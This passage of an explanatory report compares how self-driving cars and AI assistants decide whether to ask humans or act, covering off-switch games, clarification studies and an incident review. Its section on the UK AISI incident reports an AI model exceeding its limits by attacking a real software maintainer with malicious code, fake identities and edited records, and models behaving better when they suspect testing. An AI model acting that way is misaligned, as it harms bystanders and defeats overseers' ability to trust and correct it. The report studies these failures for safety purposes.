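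The blackout marker would not have helped with the crowds after the fireworks in July 2026, when Waymos blocked junctions again. A time limit on waiting is a more general safeguard. If a car has had no answer after, say, 30 seconds, it could do the safest thing it can on its own, such as pulling over or taking its turn as at any four-way stop.

Several companies already design their cars to pull over if they can't communicate with staff in time, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. In the blackout, the problem was that too few people were available to answer, and the connection may still have been working. A time limit should therefore apply whenever no answer has arrived, even if the connection works.

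### When the human is wrong

A quick answer can also cause trouble. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the federal accident investigator's preliminary findings on an incident in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving towards a school bus that had stopped on the other side of an undivided road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, so the law required traffic to stop.

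The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

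All seven companies that Markey's office questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. A car can reject advice to drive into an obstacle it can detect, but the Waymo in Austin could not judge whether the advice was safe without knowing the fact it had asked about.

Markey's office also says the agent may have had no US driving licence or may have received outdated information because of a slow connection. Half of Waymo's remote staff work abroad and need only a local licence, but this agent was in Michigan. Waymo's median delay for staff in the United States is about 0.15 seconds each way. That would not explain the mistake, since the stop arms were still out when the car set off. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

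The software could treat an answer as strong evidence, not as fact. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus's signals are active and asks staff, who get such questions wrong 2% of the time, whether they are. By Bayes' rule, a "No" lowers the 90% to about 15.5%. If passing the bus while its signals are active is as bad as losing 1,000 seconds, driving on is still as bad as losing about 155 seconds on average, which is probably much longer than the children need to board.

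The car should therefore stay where it is and ask someone else. A second "No" would lower the chance to about 0.4% if the two people's mistakes are independent. They may not be if both are looking at the same poor picture. Second opinions also add to staff workload, so they make most sense when a wrong answer could kill someone.

The school-bus violations of autumn 2025 had a different cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that cars stopped or slowed for a bus, then set off again because the software had calculated that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up such vehicles, and in August it had changed how the software predicted other road users' movements. The attempt to avoid blocking the road led the cars to set off when they should have waited. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and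 had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

The violations continued, however. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,895 cars to determine whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, and lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

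The Austin total must be higher than that. NHTSA had cited 19 incidents there by November 2025, when Tanya Topka asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district had requested. At least three more followed: two on 12 and 14 January, and one on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

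Waymo responds that it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*). That is encouraging, but a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation.

More staff would not have prevented the violations of autumn 2025, because the software was confident enough to drive on without requesting help. On 12 January the car did request help, so the answer it received also needs investigating. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their staff step in. Without that figure, a city can't estimate how many staff a fleet would need in a blackout, or how many wrong answers to expect on an ordinary day.

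## What the evidence implies for AI assistants

An AI assistant that edits documents or writes code can also stop and ask for clarification, usually from the person it is working for. Researchers have tested some of the lessons from robots and cars on such assistants. Others are still inferences, and some may not carry over, because an assistant and the person it works for mostly share a goal, while a taxi and a pedestrian compete for the same piece of road.

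### What an assistant may be unsure of

Suppose a manager asks an assistant to "clean up" her team's shared folder. The assistant may be unsure of the goal, since she could want the files sorted or the old ones deleted. It may also be unsure how much authority it has, because she gave it access to the folder but some of the files belong to her colleagues. If one colleague has left a note asking everyone not to touch his files, the assistant also has to work out whose instructions to follow.

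More evidence about the manager mostly helps the assistant work out what she wants. It can look at how she tidied other folders, much as a self-driving taxi uses a pedestrian's speed and posture. But her habits reveal little about whether she is allowed to delete a colleague's files, because that depends on the team's rules.

The failures on the road have rough counterparts in the office. An assistant freezes when it asks a manager about every file, or stops work because any change might be wrong. If it waits for her answer while she, not having seen the question, waits for it to finish, they are in deadlock. The closest thing to bullying is deleting files on a guess, so that her colleagues, whose needs should have come first, have to spend an afternoon restoring them.

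### When a question is worth asking

An assistant can decide whether to ask or act by the same rule as a robot. It asks when it expects acting on its best guess to do more harm than asking would. If a question would take 2 minutes of a manager's time, for example, the assistant asks only when the expected loss from guessing is greater than the loss of those 2 minutes.

| Chance that the guess is wrong | Time lost if it is | Expected loss | Decision |
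|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 minutes | 3 minutes | Ask |
| 10% | 10 minutes | 1 minute | Act |
| 1% | 600 minutes | 6 minutes | Ask |

An assistant that asked only when it was unsure would wrongly fail to ask in the last case, where it is 99% confident but a mistake would destroy 10 hours of work.

The rule assumes that the answer will settle the matter. If the manager's answer would prevent only half of the mistakes in the first case, the question saves 1.5 minutes and is no longer worth the 2 minutes it takes. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) makes the same comparison for assistants that answer ambiguous queries. Each question carries a set penalty, and asking is worthwhile only if it raises expected accuracy by more than that penalty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) lets users set how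 heavily to weigh factors such as the effort of reading a question, the effort of answering it and the harm from a wrong action.

Assistants in the 2025 study could also answer several interpretations of a request at once. If the manager asks for last year's sales and the assistant can't tell whether she means the calendar or financial year, it can give both figures. Reading the extra figure takes her a few seconds, so this is better than asking her or guessing, although the same approach doesn't work for deleting files.

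The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more time it wastes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined the use of Claude Code, the company's programming assistant. Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a user's message and its next stop, but the longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted over 45 minutes. A question that takes 2 minutes is never worth asking to avoid wasting 45 seconds. When a wrong guess would waste 45 minutes, the assistant should ask at the start if its chance of being wrong is above about 4%.

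An assistant can also begin work and state its assumption, for example that it will move old files to an archive and delete nothing. This is like braking early for a pedestrian, because it gives the manager time to object before anything has gone wrong. If she agrees, she doesn't have to reply, so it takes less effort than answering a question. But she has to be watching, and the first steps have to be easy to undo.

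All of this depends on a realistic estimate of the chance of being wrong, which is what KnowNo's calibration provides for robots.

### Assistance games

The rule treats each question separately. An *assistance game* covers the whole job, including what an assistant can learn by watching. As Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, explain, Fern and others introduced the idea in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and others in 2016, under different names. A person and an assistant act in the same environment and share the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both try to maximise

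E[sum over t of γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ)]

Here s_t is the situation at step t, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the assistant, and θ is the goal that only the person knows. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Since its reward depends on the person's real goal, the assistant gains by learning that goal.

Most chat assistants learn in part from people's ratings of their responses. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this training gives assistants little reason to ask clarifying questions, because a question rarely looks like the best single reply. It can also reward responses that fool the rater, which an assistance game does not.

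Until recently, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, with about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals, set in a version of Minecraft. A person has a plan for a house, and the assistant has to help build it without seeing the plan. Correctly adding or removing a block earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1.

The assistant froze when trained with PPO, a standard learning method. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. That helped slightly, but they warn that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself, which would amount to bullying the person it is meant to help.

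AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and a planner uses these estimates to choose the assistant's move. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 245 to 179, while an assistant that imitated a human helper built about 3%.

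Real participants then built the same house alone and with three different helpers, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If someone removed one or two blocks from a wall that was too high, the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

The Minecraft result is good evidence that an assistant can act usefully while still unsure of the goal. But a wrong block is easy to remove, and the assistant could not ask questions in words. Laidlaw and colleagues only outline how to train language models this way.

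### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to work out when a machine has reason to let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action worth U to a person, but doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for her to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose an assistant has a plan that will save the manager 10 minutes with a probability of 80% and cost her 20 minutes otherwise. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 minutes on average. If the assistant waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 8 minutes. In general, the gain from waiting is

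min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first term is the average benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off, and the second is the average harm it would risk by acting at once. In the example they are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4 minutes. If the person decides rationally, the gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch.

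The result depends on both the robot's uncertainty and the person's judgement. If the manager makes the wrong decision at random one time in ten, waiting is still worth 6.8 minutes. It stops being worthwhile once she is wrong more than a third of the time. But if the assistant is 99% sure that its plan is good, it gains by waiting only if she is wrong less than about 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

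An overconfident assistant can apply the same reasoning to a competent adult, treating her objection as a mistake when its own 99% estimate is wrong. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm that a robot must be uncertain about what the person wants if it is to leave the off switch alone. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

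The original game also has no penalty for waiting. When checking takes time, the ask-or-act rule applies again. At 99% confidence, the assistant can gain at most 0.2 minutes by waiting, so it should go ahead if the manager would need 2 minutes to check the plan. The off-switch result therefore supports letting people interrupt, which causes little delay, but not seeking approval before every step. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to jobs with many steps, and includes the original game as a special case.

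Even a rational person may not know enough to decide well. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), someone wants help deleting files. Only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which one its code works on. Code for the new system would crash the old one. If the assistant always waits for her decision, she stops it whenever she has the old system, even when the code would have worked. The two can sometimes do better if the assistant doesn't wait. In practice, the assistant could tell her which system the code is for, an option a car at a crossing rarely has.

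### When principals disagree

The off-switch game has one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave adding a second to future work. Suppose an assistant is about to delete old files, which would save a manager 10 minutes but give her colleague 30 minutes of extra work. She would let the assistant proceed, and he would switch it off. Both would be right about what they want, so asking them more questions would not reveal a shared goal.

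Adding up the minutes would favour keeping the files. But people who know the assistant does this can exaggerate their losses to get what they want. This method would also let a user with a good enough reason for wanting customer data override an employer's ban on sharing it.

Road users often settle conflicts by right of way, and an assistant needs something similar when two people's requests conflict. A company could decide in advance that its rules limit what any employee may request, that the manager sets the team's priorities, and that nobody deletes a file without its owner's consent. If the rules don't cover a case, the assistant can do whatever both people accept, such as sorting the files, and tell them both what is still unresolved.

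The assistant also has to apply those rules consistently. If it refuses a forbidden request twice and gives in the third time, users will learn to ask three times, a form of exploited yielding that harms the employer. These suggestions come from traffic and ordinary office practice, not from experiments with assistants.

### Do assistants notice that something is missing?

An assistant can apply the ask-or-act rule only if it notices that it is guessing. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 real software problems. A language model shortened each description, leaving out details that a programmer would need. A second language model played the user and used the full description to answer questions.

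In one experiment, the assistants received either the full or the shortened description, and the instructions encouraged questions to different degrees.

| Model and instruction | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that it may ask | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, told to check carefully | 91% | 24% |
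| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any of the three instructions | 0% | 0% |

Llama asked questions almost regardless of the input it received, while Qwen never asked any. Simply encouraging questions therefore works badly as a general remedy, much as giving a car a single setting for boldness does. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would have missed any that an assistant asked later, after looking around.

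Half of the descriptions in the test were incomplete. If only one in ten were, about 75% of the tasks on which Sonnet 4 asked a question under the strongest instruction would need one. For Sonnet 3.5 in the table, the figure would be only 30%, although it missed fewer of the incomplete descriptions. Users might soon start to ignore questions that are mostly unnecessary.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how today's best assistants perform. The shortened descriptions were also vaguer than most real ones, which tend to include some error messages or code. This vagueness probably made the gaps easier to spot.

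### What questions gain

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the assistants to ask questions. The assistants then solved up to 74% more problems than they did with the shortened description alone. Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many as it did with the full description, while Llama solved only 54% as many.

Asking more questions did not always help. Qwen asked an average of six per problem and Sonnet 4 asked four, yet they obtained nearly the same amount of information. Sonnet 4 searched the code first and asked only about what it could not find. Deepseek often asked about technical details that a user would not know. If each question takes 2 minutes and a failed repair wastes an hour, four questions save time only if they raise the chance of success by more than 13 percentage points.

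A model told to find out what someone wants may not ask about that. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), researchers gave several open models a person's plan and a description of a robot's goals, then told them to ask about the person's true goals. Most of the questions were about how the plan and the robot's goals fitted together. For one model, Qwen, less than 20% of the questions were purely about clarifying goals.

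Training can improve an assistant's clarifying questions, but the simulated users have to be realistic. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewarded assistants for each piece of information they obtained. The simulated user revealed the next detail in response to any vague question, such as whether there was anything else to add. The assistants learned to keep repeating such questions, which failed on harder tasks that needed specific ones. Training with a stricter simulated user fixed this. Robots have the same problem when they train among simulated pedestrians who yield too readily.

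*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) tested a trained assistant with real people. Its results were closer to what was intended than the untrained version's, and it used less than half as much text on average, counting its internal reasoning. It asked fewer yes-or-no questions, and people's answers contained less hedging and speculation. Asking questions doesn't always save computation, though. In Ambig-SWE, it raised Sonnet 4's average number of steps from 65 to 75.

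### When people tire of questions

Ambig-SWE can't show when people get tired of questions, because its users are simulated and don't get tired. The closest evidence is from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Some experienced users were presumably tired of clicking "approve", but they may also have come to trust the assistant or just changed a default setting that didn't suit them. Experienced users still supervised the assistant, interrupting it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct it or supply missing technical context.

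Approving an action is also different from answering a real question. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was seeking approval or confirmation only 11% of the time. It offered a choice between approaches 35% of the time and asked about a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This fits the ask-or-act rule, since complex tasks leave more room for serious mistakes.

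Anthropic acknowledges that the assistant may still ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude also did the classifying, so the percentages are rough. A better test would randomly vary how often an assistant asks similar users questions, then measure when they start answering carelessly. An assistant that gets a careless "yes" to an important question may be worse off than one that never asked, because it takes the answer as permission.

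### Harm to a software maintainer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well AI agents could break into simulated computer networks. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

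In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When somebody challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer, a bystander who had never heard of the test, refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

One explanation is that the model misread what its principals wanted. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, switched off some safety filters and not told it to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, the instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. The model also repeatedly described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise.

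In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. Agents on long jobs periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue with simulated tools, so nobody was at risk, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

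After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 samples.

Clear limits would therefore probably have reduced the risk, but a better understanding of who the maintainer was might not have, because the model could already give the right answer when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues tested six other models in this way, and five of them also often attacked after answering that attacking would cause harm. For some of those five, the gap between answer and action depended on how the researchers worded the question.

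The model's reasoning also favoured continuing. The project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, from which the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent. But a human programmer who uses such tools would have the same file, so it should not have changed the odds. The clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified all supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning".

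The ask-or-act rule would have given a clear answer if the model had counted the maintainer's loss. Suppose it was 90% sure that the maintainer was simulated, and attacking a real person was as bad as losing 10,000 minutes. The expected loss would be 1,000 minutes, enough to justify almost any question. An agent with nobody to ask should compare that loss with what it would lose by stopping, which here was only a failed test. A model that counts only its own progress on the task will go ahead, like a taxi that counts only its passenger's time.

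Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. The newer Anthropic models did so in at most 1%, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, so part of the improvement may come from behaving well when they think they are being observed. GPT-6 Astra usually concluded that its tools were fake, so its result is also hard to interpret.

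The most useful finding for people who buy or test assistants is that an assistant's answers can differ from its actions. People can come to rely too much on a correct answer about its limits, just as they can on the light strip of a car that may not stop. Testers need to watch what the assistant does in the middle of a hard task. AISI has also decided to restrict internet access in its tests and to monitor them as they run. Neither measure requires the agent to understand anyone's intent.

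### Where the comparison with traffic breaks down

Assistants can undo many of their mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job with 125 actions would include one irreversible step on average. This suggests that assistants should ask most of their questions before irreversible steps and usually do the rest without asking.

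Unlike the players in Chicken, a principal and an assistant also aren't competing for space. The manager and her assistant both lose if they misunderstand each other, and neither gains by making the other back down. An assistant that always follows her legitimate instructions is doing its job, so it has no reason to refuse occasionally just to stay unpredictable.

The game of chicken is a better model when an assistant deals with people or agents who want something different. Suppose two companies use AI agents to negotiate a price. If one agent accepts every "final offer", the other will learn to make them early, so the first agent has to be willing to walk away sometimes. That threat is credible and, unlike a car that might not stop, puts nobody in danger.

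Bystanders to an AI assistant's work are in a weaker position than pedestrians. The woman at the kerb can see the taxi and step back, but the maintainer could not see that the accounts pressing him belonged to one AI agent, and the manager's colleagues may not know that an assistant is working in their folder until the files are gone. The traffic research offers little help with this, because almost all of it assumes that people can see the machine.

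The table shows which of the lessons researchers have tested on assistants.

| Lesson | Basis |
|---|---|
| Asking for missing details improves results | Tested, with simulated users and with people |
| Training with overly helpful simulated users teaches bad habits | Tested on language models and on robots in crowds |
| An assistant can help while it is still unsure of the goal | Tested with people, but only in Minecraft |
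| Knowing that an action is harmful may not prevent it | Tested on language models in simulated cyberattacks |
| An uncertain machine gains by leaving its off switch alone | Proved for a simple game with one roughly rational person |
| Stating an assumption early lets people object in time | Inferred from braking and legible movement |
| Fixed rules should settle whose instructions count | Inferred from right of way |
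| An agent that always gives way to rivals will lose out | Inferred from Chicken and from cautious vehicles |
| Many copies of an assistant may all need help at once | Inferred from Waymo's blackout |
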